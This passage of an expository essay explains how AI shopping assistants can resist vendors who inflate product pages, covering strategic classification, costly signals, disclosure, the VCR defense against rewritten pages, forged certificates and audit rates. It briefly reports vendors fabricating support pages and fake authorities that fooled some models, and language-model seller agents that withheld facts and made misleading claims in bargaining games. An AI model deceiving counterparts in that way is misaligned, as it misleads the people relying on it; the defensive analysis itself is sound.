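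Suppose a language model makes copywriting ten times as productive, so that an hour adds 30 points to the page. The vendor can then match an hour of improving the software in 44 minutes, with 4 minutes of copywriting and 40 of arranging reviews. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that in such a case no rule that rewards higher scores, however complicated, can get the vendor to spend any time on the software. They also prove that whenever any rule of this kind can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum can too. To restore the incentive, the developer would have to find another feature that improvement raises and copywriting doesn't.

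Choosing such a feature takes more than data on which vendors are good. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of an employer who notices that skilled programmers contribute more to open-source projects. Rewarding contributions produces better programmers if contributing makes people more skilled, but only more contributions if skilled people simply contribute more. The employer's records may look the same either way.

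Miller and colleagues define a rule's improvement as the average true quality after people respond to it, minus the average before. They prove that designing rules with positive improvement is as hard as discovering cause and effect, so no method can succeed using correlations alone. Anyone with a reliable method could apply it to a series of problems and work out from the answers which features cause which.

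To choose which features to reward, the developer has to know both what causes quality and how hard each kind of change would be for vendors. Rewarding only the causes of quality isn't enough. A long list of charity customers, for instance, is a result of good software, but if winning real customers is easier than inventing them, a rule that rewards the list will still lead vendors to improve their software.

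Miller and colleagues' argument also limits where Milli and colleagues' theorem applies. The theorem assumes that looking more likely to qualify always costs more, and choosing a cost function with that property requires causal knowledge too. The assumption fails for claims that cost nothing to copy.

### Keeping the rule secret

In the example with the bar at 80, a developer who hides the bar to prevent gaming can only do harm. No vendor below 60 would find it worthwhile to reach 80 even if it knew the number, so secrecy isn't needed to keep those vendors out. But a vendor at 65, which deserves a place, will miss out if it guesses 75 and inflates its page only that far, or if it guesses 90 and decides not to try.

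*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra error that comes from hiding a rule. It gives a condition under which hiding the rule adds error, so that publishing it is the better policy. Secrecy could still help a developer that left the bar at 60 if vendors who didn't know the bar left their pages unchanged. That seems unlikely now, because Xie, Rauch and Zhang found in simulations of hiring and lending that a language model can give useful advice on a rule it hasn't seen.

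Secrecy also affects some groups more than others. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes earlier research in which groups learn about a rule from different samples of past decisions, and this difference alone leads to unfair outcomes.

*Bayesian Strategic Classification* considers a middle course, in which the decision maker reveals part of the rule. In the example, announcing that the bar is no higher than 80 would be enough. Good vendors would aim for 80, which would still be out of reach for bad ones. When a language model does the ranking, partial disclosure may be all that a developer can offer.

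### Leaving part of the decision to chance

When inflation costs 0.02 per point, no bar separates good vendors from bad ones. The most accurate fixed bar rejects everyone, which is right for the 60% of vendors that don't deserve a place but doesn't help the treasurer. The assistant does better with a lottery that gives each vendor a percentage chance equal to the score its page implies, so a score of 65 gives a 65% chance of acceptance. Inflating by one point then raises the vendor's chance by one percentage point, which is worth 0.02, the same as it costs. Vendors gain nothing by inflating, so they may as well be accurate. The assistant now gives the right verdict 74% of the time, and the social burden from inflation is zero.

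*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) shows more generally that random rules can be more accurate and more efficient than fixed ones. The lottery works because every point is worth the same small amount, whereas with a fixed bar, the last point needed to reach the bar is worth the whole place.

The treasurer asks only once and may be unlucky with the lottery, which still accepts a vendor at 55 more often than not. The assistant also has to commit to the lottery. Once the pages are accurate, it could do better on the next question by accepting exactly those vendors that show 60 or more, but vendors would then start inflating again.

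Randomization can also make competition in a ranking fairer. Liu and colleagues compare ways of rewarding applicants by rank, including some that give everyone within a range of ranks the same chance of being selected. They find that randomization can narrow the gaps in welfare and access between applicants with more and fewer resources. If an assistant picked at random among the ten best-matching vendors, a large vendor would gain nothing by paying to move from fifth place to first. But the vendors in tenth and eleventh place would still have a strong reason to outdo each other.

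### From scores to sentences

In these models, the developer knows the cost of each change to a profile. Hardt and colleagues had to estimate those costs for their spam test, which used 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assigned a cost of 1 to changes that would make spam less useful, such as removing a phone number, and 0.1 to changes that would not, such as adding words. The simulated spammers responded to somewhat different costs from the ones estimated, but the method still beat a standard classifier, even when there was only a little gaming. Rough estimates may therefore be enough if some features are costly to change.

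A product page has few such features, and the number of changed words is a poor measure of a change's cost. Deleting "not" from "does not produce the regulator's annual return" removes one word but could lead to complaints and refunds, while rewriting the whole page in a livelier style leads to neither. A developer would have to estimate the cost of each claim from what the vendor stands to lose if it is false.

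To set the bar, a developer needs to know only how many points a vendor will add, not the vendor's gain and cost separately. The developer could estimate this by having language models rewrite the pages of products of known quality and recording how far the scores rise. The estimate would go out of date with each new model, and it would differ between vendors, as it did between the sellers in *Toolflation*. Assistants are therefore closer to the setting of Hu and colleagues, where a single bar favors whoever inflates most easily, than to that of Hardt and colleagues, where the developer can fully correct for gaming.

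The developer can't set a fixed cut-off for a short list of recommendations, because it depends on the other vendors. A vendor with an accurate page can therefore lose its place to a worse vendor that inflates its claims, even when the assistant wasn't trained to expect gaming.

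## Which signals are too costly or too checkable to fake?

An assistant that discounts claims or raises its threshold still has to estimate how much each vendor exaggerates on its page. It depends less on that estimate if it uses signals that a worse vendor can't afford to copy, such as a generous refund offer, or can't copy convincingly, such as a certificate that the certifying body will confirm.

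### How costly is costly enough?

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how an act that takes a lot of money or effort can reveal quality even without improving it. His example was education, which might help employers identify able workers simply because able people find it easier to complete.

A money-back guarantee can work the same way. Suppose a top rank is worth 6 to any vendor, and the assistant gives it to vendors whose guarantee lasts a required number of months. Each month of the guarantee costs a bad vendor 3 and a good vendor 1, because few of the good vendor's customers ask for refunds.

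If the assistant requires a one-month guarantee, a bad vendor pays 3 for a rank worth 6, so it copies the offer. At two months it would only break even, and beyond that it would lose money. A good vendor profits from any guarantee shorter than six months. If vendors that would only break even stay out, any requirement between two and six months separates the two kinds. Two months wastes the least because the good vendor keeps 4 of the 6. At five months it would keep only 1, and the assistant would learn nothing more.

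This works because of Spence's condition: each month costs a bad vendor more than a good one. The separation gets more expensive as the two costs approach each other. A bad vendor might cut its cost by making refunds tedious to claim, for example:

| Bad vendor's cost per month | Shortest guarantee that separates | What a good vendor keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 months | 4 |
| 2 | 3 months | 3 |
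| 1.5 | 4 months | 2 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 1 |
| 1 | None | |

If each month of guarantee costs both vendors 1, a bad vendor also gains by offering any guarantee that a good vendor would offer, so the guarantee no longer distinguishes them.

A tool that cuts everyone's costs by the same proportion does less harm, because the assistant can require more of the signal. If a month costs a good vendor 0.1 and a bad one 0.3, the assistant can require 20 months, which still costs the good vendor 2. But some signals have an upper limit. Once every applicant can produce a letter perfectly tailored to its reader, an employer can't raise the requirement any further.

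A signal can also fail because the reward for a top rank has grown. If more buyers start to rely on assistants and a top rank becomes worth 12, bad vendors will pay for two months, and the assistant will have to require four months instead.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

The best field evidence on what happens when a tool makes a signal easy to produce comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a written proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button.

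Galdin and Silbert had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the particular job. Near-copies of a worker's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. They also measured effort as the time between a worker's first opening the job post and applying.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as a price cut of $25.67, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. In applications after March 2024, the same improvement equaled a price cut of $14.85.

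In the earlier period, employers had good reason to care about proposals. Workers who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one, and among those hired, a higher proposal score predicted a finished job with a five-star rating. In the later period, effort still predicted good work, but employers can't see effort, and the score no longer predicted the rating. Among proposals written with the site's tool, the ones that took longer scored lower.

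The signal had taken little work to produce, since the average worker spent about a minute and a half on an application. Employers rewarded evidence that a worker had read the job post, but the estimates show no clear reward for correct English, a professional tone or other general qualities.

The proposals' scores varied more than before, although one might expect language models to have made the proposals all look alike. To tell whether a signal still works, a developer therefore has to check that the differences between pages still predict quality, not just that pages still differ.

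Galdin and Silbert modeled the market before ChatGPT, then removed the proposals from the model to estimate who gains and loses. Without them, simulated employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Reputation and the other information employers could see were a poor substitute, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Able workers also tended to have higher costs, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had to choose mostly on price.

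That simulation removes the signal completely, whereas in the real market it had only weakened. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the site's writing tool using more than 5 million cover letters from 2023 and a simpler measure of tailoring, based on shared keywords. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Yet they found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the five months after the launch. They didn't estimate the ability of the people hired, so less able workers may have filled the same number of jobs.

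Other experiments suggest the same. In one set, according to Columbia Business School, generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less-qualified ones by 4% to 9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) finds that language models improve weaker applicants' letters most, though mainly in standard passages that recruiters care little about.

A detailed page about restricted donations used to be a signal of the same kind, because a vendor that had worked with charities could write it more easily than one that hadn't. Now any vendor can produce such a page in seconds. A refund still costs as much as it did before, but only vendors that honor their refund offers pay it, so most costly signals are useful to an assistant only if it can also check them.

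### Reading silence as bad news

Checkable evidence has an advantage over costly signals because the assistant may also be able to learn about the vendors that don't provide it. Suppose a laboratory tests accounting software and gives every product a score of 20, 40, 60 or 80, each equally common. A vendor can publish its score or withhold it, but can't change it.

If every vendor kept quiet, the assistant would assume the average, 50, so vendors with 60 or 80 would do better to publish. Once they have, only vendors with 20 or 40 are still silent, so the assistant reads silence as 30, and vendors with 40 publish too. Only vendors with 20 are then silent, which reveals their score, so the assistant learns every score without being able to demand any. Economists call this process *unraveling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described it in separate papers in 1981.

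Unraveling stops early if some vendors have no score to publish, which is the case that Ronald Dye analyzed in 1985. In his model, which *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) uses as an example, a party with evidence can reveal it or say nothing, and a party without evidence can only say nothing. A vendor with a poor score can then hide among the vendors that never took the test. If the untested products are as good on average as the tested ones, the example works out as follows:

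| Products never tested | Tested vendors that keep quiet | How the assistant reads silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | Those with 20 | 20 |
| 10% | Those with 20 | 29 |
| 50% | Those with 20 or 40 | 43 |

The untested vendors deserve 50 on average, so they lose in both of the lower rows, and they lose more when testing is common.

Vendors may also stay silent for other reasons, such as when a test report might reveal something useful to competitors. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) treats all such reasons as a disclosure cost that only the party knows. It finds that uncertainty about these costs can lead parties to publish unfavorable as well as favorable evidence, so a vendor that shows a mediocre score isn't necessarily making a mistake.

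Unraveling also depends on readers assuming the worst when information is withheld, and people often don't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which a sender knew a number and could reveal it to a reader or withhold it. Senders revealed good numbers and withheld bad ones. Without repeated feedback, many readers assumed the withheld numbers were better than they were, and the senders who withheld numbers predicted the readers' responses accurately on average.

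Checkable evidence tells readers more than claims they can't check. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) compared the two in one experiment. In one version, senders could misreport what they knew, and in the other they could only conceal it. When senders had little ability to commit in advance, they revealed less checkable information than theory predicts, and they were more honest than predicted when their claims couldn't be checked. Readers still learned more from the checkable messages.

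A language model that reads a product page may well make the same mistake as the trusting readers, because a missing test score gives it no text to react to. Sellers that run on language models exploit such gaps. In the bargaining games of *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), agents built on all five models rarely lied outright about their private information, but they consistently made misleading claims or withheld facts that would have helped the other side. A developer can correct for missing facts by giving the assistant a fixed list to look for on every page and deciding beforehand how to score any that are absent.

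### Making sure that evidence never lowers a score

Scoring a blank is difficult because some blanks are innocent. Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, illustrate the problem with US college admissions, where applicants can submit scores from either of two tests, the SAT and the ACT. A college can't tell an applicant who took only the ACT from one who took both and hid a bad SAT score. In their example, each test result is either high or low, and the eight possible combinations are equally common:

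| SAT, ACT | Share who deserve a place | Best rule if nobody hides a score | Best rule if applicants can hide scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 90% | Accept | Accept |
| High, low | 70% | Accept | Accept |
| High, none | 60% | Accept | Accept |
| None, high | 60% | Accept | Reject |
| Low, high | 30% | Reject | Reject |
| The other three | 10% to 20% | Reject | Reject |

If nobody hides a score, the rule in the third column is wrong for 25% of applicants. But an applicant with a low SAT and a high ACT will hide the SAT and get in, which raises the error rate to 30%. The rule in the last column prevents this by rejecting everyone who took only the ACT and did well, even though most of them deserved a place. Its error rate is 27.5%.

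Krishnaswamy and colleagues' MINCUT method finds the best such rule. It divides all possible profiles into accepted and rejected ones in the way that produces the fewest wrong verdicts. If a party could turn one profile into another by hiding something, the rule can't reject the first and accept the second. Finding this division is a minimum-cut problem, which can be solved in time that grows only moderately with the number of profiles. The gaming problem that Hardt and colleagues found to be NP-hard becomes manageable when parties can hide things but not invent them.

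But the number of possible profiles grows very fast with the number of features, and most profiles never appear in the training data. When Krishnaswamy and colleagues gave MINCUT all the features in four credit datasets, without first grouping the numbers into bands, it was right about half the time, roughly what guessing would achieve.

Their other methods start from the condition behind the arrows, that showing more evidence must never lead to a worse verdict. If a rule broke this condition, the parties it penalized would hide the evidence, and the assistant would lose the information and still give them the better verdict. A rule is *incentive compatible* if each party does best by reporting honestly, which here means showing all its evidence.

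Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Krishnaswamy and colleagues' incentive-compatible version counts a missing feature as zero, allows no negative feature values, and resets any negative weight to zero after each training step. Adding a feature therefore never lowers the total.

The scale has to be reversed for measures where a higher number is worse. Suppose a vendor's software was unavailable for 3 hours last month, and the scale stops at 10 hours. The rule records 10 − 3 = 7. The rule treats silence as the worst possible report, so a vendor that reports nothing gets 0, the same as one that reports 10 hours. Almost any vendor therefore gains by reporting.

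Krishnaswamy and colleagues compared this method with ordinary logistic regression, which filled in each missing value with the average or the most common one. They removed a fifth of the values at random to imitate innocent gaps, and balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time. With all features available and numbers grouped into bands, the accuracy was:

| Credit data from | Ordinary method, nobody hides anything | Ordinary method, applicants hide what hurts them | Incentive-compatible method |
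|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 80.9% | 72.3% | 80.5% |
| Germany | 65.9% | 55.4% | 65.3% |
| Poland | 78.3% | 50.3% | 77.3% |
| Taiwan | 69.7% | 50.1% | 66.7% |

The incentive-compatible method loses at most three percentage points, while the ordinary method loses almost all its value in Poland and Taiwan. Filling in an average for a missing answer gives everyone below the average a reason to leave the answer blank. An assistant that assumes an unmentioned feature is probably typical would have the same weakness.

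These results assume that the people in the training data hid nothing for strategic reasons. Vendors' pages are already selective, so a developer would need complete records for at least some products. The assistant would also have to extract the facts from each page before applying the rule, because an extra fact could count against the vendor if a language model judged the page as a whole.

### When honesty costs nothing

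Requiring an incentive-compatible rule can be a mistake when parties can do more than withhold evidence. Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning*, give an example with equal numbers of good and bad parties. Bad parties can imitate good ones, and good parties can move to a special profile that bad ones can't reach. A rule trained in the ordinary way accepts the profile that good parties have in the honest data, so bad parties copy it and half the verdicts are wrong. A rule that accepts only the special profile makes no errors.

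The special profile serves the same purpose as the two-month guarantee. But the rule isn't incentive compatible, because good parties have to change their profiles to be accepted. Any rule that accepted them without changes would also accept the bad parties, so no incentive-compatible rule does better than a coin toss here.

Zhang and Conitzer prove that the conflict disappears when pretending is *transitive*, meaning that if A can pass for B and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. Withholding is transitive, since hiding one document and then another is the same as hiding both. Inflation often isn't. If vendors can add at most 20 points, a vendor at 40 can pass for 60 and a vendor at 60 can pass for 80, but the vendor at 40 can't pass for 80. Raising the bar to 80 therefore excludes the vendor at 40 while still letting the vendor at 60 qualify.

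Incentive compatibility also has a statistical benefit. Zhang and Conitzer show that the number of examples needed to learn a good incentive-compatible rule doesn't depend on the complexity of the family of rules the developer starts with. Requiring incentive compatibility excludes many rules that would fit the training data only by chance.

Their paper also shows that evidence can be impossible to use to overstate an amount but easy to use to understate it. A bank statement can prove that a customer has at least a certain amount of savings, but not that the customer has no more, since there could be more in another account. Named references can likewise prove that a vendor has at least fifty charity customers, but not that it is the small supplier a treasurer might prefer, because a large vendor could choose to name only a few.

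### A reward for supported facts

A vendor's page can mix checkable facts with praise, and an assistant that only penalizes the praise gives the vendor no reason to add facts. Xu and colleagues address this in their 2026 mechanism, VCR, short for verifiable-content rewards. After a vendor rewrites a page, the page's new score is

suspicion − *λ* × min(cap, credit per fact × number of supported facts).

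Suspicion is higher when the page matches rewriting patterns the platform has learned from vendors' earlier edits, and when the recent edit was large. *λ* sets the strength of the reward. In an invented example, *λ* is 1, each supported fact earns 0.1, and the cap is 0.3. A page with a suspicion of 0.6 then falls to a score of 0.3 by bringing out three supported facts, and a fourth earns nothing. The cap stops vendors from collecting unlimited credit for trivial details. The platform puts pages with lower scores earlier in the material the answering model reads, and it removes none of the pages.

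Xu and colleagues tested VCR on three benchmarks covering shopping, general and research questions, with three answering models. In most tests, they used Wu and colleagues' rewriting system as the vendor. The baselines were a written warning to the model, outright rejection of suspicious pages and removal of suspicious phrases. The main measure, "Net", adds the share of the rewritten page's visibility that the defense removes to the percentage change in visibility compared with the original page. VCR had the highest Net score in all nine combinations of benchmark and model, ahead of the strongest baseline by an average of 12.1 percentage points, with leads ranging from about 2 points to 24.

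The Net score overstates how well a defense works if rewriting had gained a lot under it to begin with. For shopping questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the original page's visibility set to 100, the published averages imply that rewriting under VCR raised visibility to about 119 before the defense brought it back to 102. Under the written warning, rewriting raised it only to about 101, so there was little gain to remove. Direct ratings of quality are more informative, and VCR's lead on them is small. On a scale from 0 to 1, a language model rated the rewritten pages 0.760 on average under VCR and 0.741 under the next-best defense, and rated the answers 0.520 and 0.515.

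Both parts of the formula matter. When Xu and colleagues removed the suspicion term, vendors received the credit for facts but kept gaming the ranking, and the Net score turned negative. When they removed the credit instead, the score stayed near zero. Telling the vendor exactly how VCR works lowered the score, but it remained well above the score for the written warning.

However, a claim counts as "supported" if the vendor's own earlier page supports it, so a patient vendor could publish a false claim in one version and be rewarded for it in the next.

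The same definition can penalize an honest vendor. Suppose a vendor adds donation tracking to its software and says so on its page. Because the old page doesn't mention the feature, the new sentence earns no credit and may count as a sign of manipulation. VCR rewards vendors for highlighting facts they have already published, but gives them no reason to improve the product.

### Asking the issuer

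Xu and colleagues chose this definition because they saw a danger in outside evidence. In one test, the vendor also created a "support page" that backed up its fabrications. When the platform checked claims against that page, it missed a substantial share of the fabrications. But a second page by the same vendor is still self-description, so the test is little evidence about checks against a source the vendor doesn't control.

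A vendor can fake a certificate by copying the certifying body's logo, producing a convincing PDF or linking to a "verification" site that it runs itself. The assistant receives all of this from the vendor, and forged authorities persuaded some of the models in Chen and colleagues' *SearchGEO* tests. Rewarding vendors for citing authorities could make this problem worse. Xu and colleagues examined which kinds of added content a platform could safely reward, and found that most added appeals to authority were unverifiable, while most added facts were supported.

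The assistant therefore has to check with the issuer, at an address it found without the vendor's help. The issuer's record has to match the certificate number and also name the vendor, because a vendor could copy a valid number from a competitor. The record also has to name the product and show that the certificate is still in force. A security certificate for a company's payroll service doesn't cover its accounting software.

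The issuer must also be trustworthy. A group of vendors could set up an impressive-sounding institute that certifies all its members and answers every query promptly. Queries can't settle which issuers to trust, so the developer must use its own judgment to draw up a list of acceptable ones. An assistant doesn't have to contact an issuer about every claim, since random checks with penalties can also deter forgery.

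Vendors that can't risk a forgery will put more effort into claims the assistant can't check. *Verification Required* (2026) sets up this incentive in a game between two language models, a sender and a receiver with tools for checking some of the sender's claims. The sender is penalized if a fully reliable tool contradicts something it said, which makes a blatant lie less attractive than omission or vague persuasion. An assistant that confirms certificates but still gives credit for phrases like "ideal for charities" leaves vendors free to use vague persuasion.

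### Vendors with nothing to show

A good vendor may lack evidence because it is small or new. A £2,000 certificate costs £2 per customer for a vendor with 1,000 customers, but £100 per customer for a vendor with 20. Costly signals can also exclude such a vendor, because a signal that is cheaper for richer vendors will sort vendors by wealth. Suppose a few refunds in the same month could bankrupt a small vendor with good software, so that each month of the guarantee effectively costs it 3.5. Two months would cost it 7 for a rank worth 6, so it doesn't offer the guarantee, and the assistant takes it for a bad vendor.

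VCR also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because a new page has no earlier version and so can't earn credit. On Freelancer.com, the correlation between callbacks and the site's reputation score rose by 22% as tailored letters lost their value. Cui and colleagues warn that this shift may favor established workers over newcomers.

The assistant can't simply be lenient toward vendors that have no evidence because, as Krishnaswamy and colleagues point out, any party could then get in by hiding all its evidence. They compare the parties shut out for lack of evidence to immigrants who can't get a credit card because they have no credit history.

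The assistant can accept more than one kind of evidence. Krishnaswamy and colleagues prove that every incentive-compatible rule, meaning one under which no party gains by withholding data, amounts to a set of tests, each with its own required evidence. A party succeeds if it passes any one of them. A large vendor might qualify with a certificate, and a small one by having three charities confirm that they use its software. Each test has to be hard enough to stop bad vendors, because they will choose whichever is easiest for them.

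The issuer can also help by publishing a list of every product it has tested, even if it lets vendors decide whether to publish their results. The assistant could then distinguish a vendor that is hiding a bad score from one that never took the test. Vendors of poor software might respond by avoiding the test, so the assistant should excuse a missing result only when it can confirm an innocent reason, such as that the product launched after the last round of testing.

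## How often must claims be checked to make lying unprofitable?

An assistant that checked every certificate with its issuer would catch nearly all the forgeries, but each query takes time and some cost money. It could instead *audit* claims, which means checking a random share of them, with a penalty for those caught lying that is large enough to make lying unprofitable on average.

In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied lenders who must pay to find out how a borrower's project turned out, a problem known as costly state verification. In the best contract, the lender inspects only when the borrower reports too little money to repay in full, since a borrower who repays in full gains nothing by lying. Gary Becker had argued in 1968 that offenders weigh a punishment by their chance of getting caught. An authority could therefore halve its inspections and double its fines without encouraging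 crime, and would save money because fines cost less than inspectors.

### The deterrence condition

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) adds audits to Hardt and colleagues' game. The decision maker still publishes a scoring rule. For each claim that a party could fake, it also announces the probability of detecting a fake and the penalty for being caught.

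A party that falls short can give up, improve until it qualifies, or fake a claim. What it saves by faking is its *rent*:

rent = min(cost of honest improvement, value of the prize) − cost of faking.

The value of the prize is in the formula because a party that would have to spend more than that on improving would give up instead. Faking doesn't pay if

probability of detection × loss when caught ≥ rent.

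The loss when caught is the prize plus any penalty on top of it.

Their example is a loan applicant whose score is too low. Acceptance is worth 1, rejection 0 and getting caught −1, so getting caught leaves a liar 2 worse off than being accepted. The applicant could qualify honestly by earning a credential, which lowers their payoff by 0.6, or could overstate their assets, which lowers it by 0.2. The rent is the difference, 0.4, so the lender has to detect 0.4/2, or 20%, of false asset reports. If checking a false report always exposes it, the lender can do this by checking one report in five.

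At a detection rate of 5%, overstating assets costs the applicant 0.3 on average (0.2 plus 5% of 2), so the applicant lies. At 40%, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that whether people game a feature depends on both the feature and how an institution verifies it.

The condition also covers cases that they don't work out. In this table, only the first row is their example, and the others extend it:

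| Case | Rent | Loss when caught | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faking costs 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 20% |
| Faking is free | 0.6 | 2 | 30% |
| Faking is free, and a caught party loses only the prize | 0.6 | 1 | 60% |
| The same, and the party can't improve | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The second row approximates a vendor that uses a language model to write its page. The third describes a vendor that can avoid any lasting penalty by returning under a new name after getting caught. In the last row, the vendor can't win honestly and has nothing to lose by lying, so it will lie unless detection is certain.

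When faking is free and improvement is impossible, the checking rate needed to deter lying is prize/(prize + penalty). Without a penalty, the rate is 100%. A penalty as large as the prize lowers it to 50%, and one three times as large lowers it to 25%.

### Cheap lies and the limits of lower weights

Language models have cut the cost of faking a claim. As that cost falls, the detection rate needed rises, but only up to a limit, because the rent can't exceed the prize even when faking costs nothing. The best weight on an unaudited claim, however, can keep falling toward zero. The table below compares the loan example with the earlier worked example of lower weights, where *m* measures how easy a claim is to inflate. The cost of faking falls tenfold with each row. The starting points are arbitrary, so only the trends are comparable.

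| Cost of faking | Detection rate needed | *m* | Best weight without audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 1 | 0.59 |
| 0.02 | 29% | 10 | 0.16 |
| 0.002 | 29.9% | 100 | 0.04 |

When *m* is 100, even the best weight removes only about 5% of the assistant's uncertainty about quality. An assistant that only discounts claims will end up ignoring them, while one that audits needs to check only about 50% more claims than it did at the start.

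If faking costs something, a lender that puts less weight on a claim can audit it less. Suppose the loan applicant is one point short. If the lender halves the weight on assets and the shortfall stays the same, the applicant has to overstate them by twice as much, which costs 0.4 instead of 0.2. The rent falls to 0.2, and the lender needs to detect only 10% of false reports. If faking is free, overstating by twice as much is free too, so the rent stays at 0.6 at any weight above zero.

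Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the scoring rule affects the audit problem only through the rents it creates, meaning what each kind of vendor would gain by faking. A developer can therefore calculate these rents for a candidate rule, find the best set of checks for them, and compare the result with the results for other rules. If the checks are frequent enough to stop the faking, a claim can regain the weight it would deserve if vendors were honest.

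Auditing is most useful for a claim that predicts quality well, is easy to fake and has a maximum that good vendors already reach. "Produces the regulator's annual return" is such a claim, because the best possible answer is yes. Suppose 40% of vendors have software that produces the return, the rest have no way to add it, and faking costs 0.2. Everyone makes the claim, and because there is no higher bar to set, no fixed rule does better than rejecting them all. Accepting one claimant in five at random would leave fakers with nothing to gain, but it would turn away 80% of the good vendors. If fakers lost 2 when caught, an audit that detected 40% of fakes would deter them all, and it would let in every good vendor if it never accused anyone wrongly.

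### Which claims to check

The loan applicant can also inflate their income, at a cost of 0.3. If the lender audits only assets, the applicant switches to inflating income once the detection rate for assets passes 5%, because overstating assets then costs more than 0.3 on average. To stop both lies, the lender must detect 20% of false asset reports and 15% of false income reports.

Allocating checks is simpler when each vendor has only one claim worth faking. The developer should then put the next check where it deters the most harm for its cost. As an invented example, suppose 100 vendors might lie about donation receipts, with rents spread evenly from 0 to 0.4, and 60 might lie about a security certificate, with rents spread evenly from 0 to 1. If a vendor caught lying loses 2, each extra percentage point of detection deters five more vendors from lying about receipts, but only 1.2 from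 lying about certificates. If the checks cost the same and the lies do equal harm, the developer should raise the detection rate for receipts to 20% before checking any certificates, even though the most tempting lies are about certificates.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that allocating a limited number of checks is NP-hard when vendors can fake several claims and the combinations differ between vendors. In their proof, each vendor could fake either of two claims. To stop a vendor, the developer has to detect half the fakes of both, because a vendor that can't safely fake one will fake the other. The claims can be drawn as dots, with a line for each vendor joining the two claims it could fake. If the budget covers *k* claims at the required rate, the developer stops the most vendors by choosing the *k* dots with the most lines between them.

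That puzzle includes finding a group whose members are all connected to one another. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also argued that no fast method can find even a rough approximation, but their argument relied on the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that AI systems refuted the hypothesis about a month later. The proof of NP-hardness doesn't depend on the hypothesis.

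The fixed limit on checks makes the problem hard. If the developer pays for each check and can buy as many as it wants, a fast method finds the allocation that best balances deterrence and cost. The problem is also manageable when there are few claims to audit, such as half a dozen fields in a product feed. A small team of human reviewers responsible for hundreds of kinds of claim could face the hard version.

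This assumes that a small lie is as easy to detect as a large one. If large lies are easier to spot, a party may do better by spreading its exaggeration over several claims. For example, a vendor might slightly overstate its uptime, customer numbers and list of integrations instead of inventing a certificate.

### Why some lying should remain

An established vendor has more to lose from getting caught than one that opened last week, so a single detection rate deters some vendors and not others. Take 100 vendors that would each save 0.6 by lying, and suppose that each percentage point of detection costs the developer as much as one undeterred liar does:

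| Detection rate | Vendors it deters | Total deterred | Total minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 that would lose 3 | 50 | 30 |
| 30% | 30 more that would lose 2 | 80 | 50 |
| 60% | 20 more that would lose 1 | 100 | 40 |

The best audit rate is 30%, which leaves 20 vendors lying. Stopping them too would double the cost of the audit. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a general version of this result and conclude that the best audit hasn't failed just because some lying continues. The vendors that still lie are those with the least to lose, and they may be the ones a treasurer most needs to avoid.

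A developer also has to learn what the rents are. It can't observe them directly, because a vendor deterred by the audit looks the same as one that never thought of lying. It has to try different audit rates and observe the results, and it incurs losses while it learns. If vendors' rents vary smoothly and each vendor has one claim worth faking, the total loss from learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials. If many vendors have exactly the same rent, the loss can grow with the two-thirds power instead, because a rate slightly below the right one deters none of them. Over a million trials, ignoring constant factors, the loss is on the order of 1,000 in the first case and can reach the order of 10,000 in the second.

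### When checks accuse honest vendors

A check can fail an honest vendor because a register lists it under its legal name and its website uses a brand name, for example. Suppose that 40% of vendors qualify, the rest can only fake, faking is free, and getting caught again costs 2. For every ten percentage points of fakes that the audit detects, it also wrongly rejects 1% of honest vendors. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's formula then gives:

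| Fakes detected | Honest vendors wrongly rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 40% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 54% |
| 50% | 5% | 98% |
| 100% | 10% | 96% |

Accuracy jumps when 50% of claims are checked because the last faker gives up at that rate. Checking more often deters nobody else and only increases the number of honest vendors rejected. The right amount of auditing is therefore the least that makes lying unprofitable, even when more is feasible.

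The developer could follow Becker and cut the number of false accusations by punishing more severely. With a penalty of 20 instead of 2, a detection rate of 5% would be enough, and the audit would wrongly reject only one honest vendor in 200. A developer that cares only about correct decisions and the cost of checking will always prefer the harshest penalty allowed. But each wrongly rejected vendor would then lose 20. And if the developer kept detecting half of all fakes at that penalty, an honest vendor's 5% chance of losing 20 would cancel out the prize of 1, so it might not take part.

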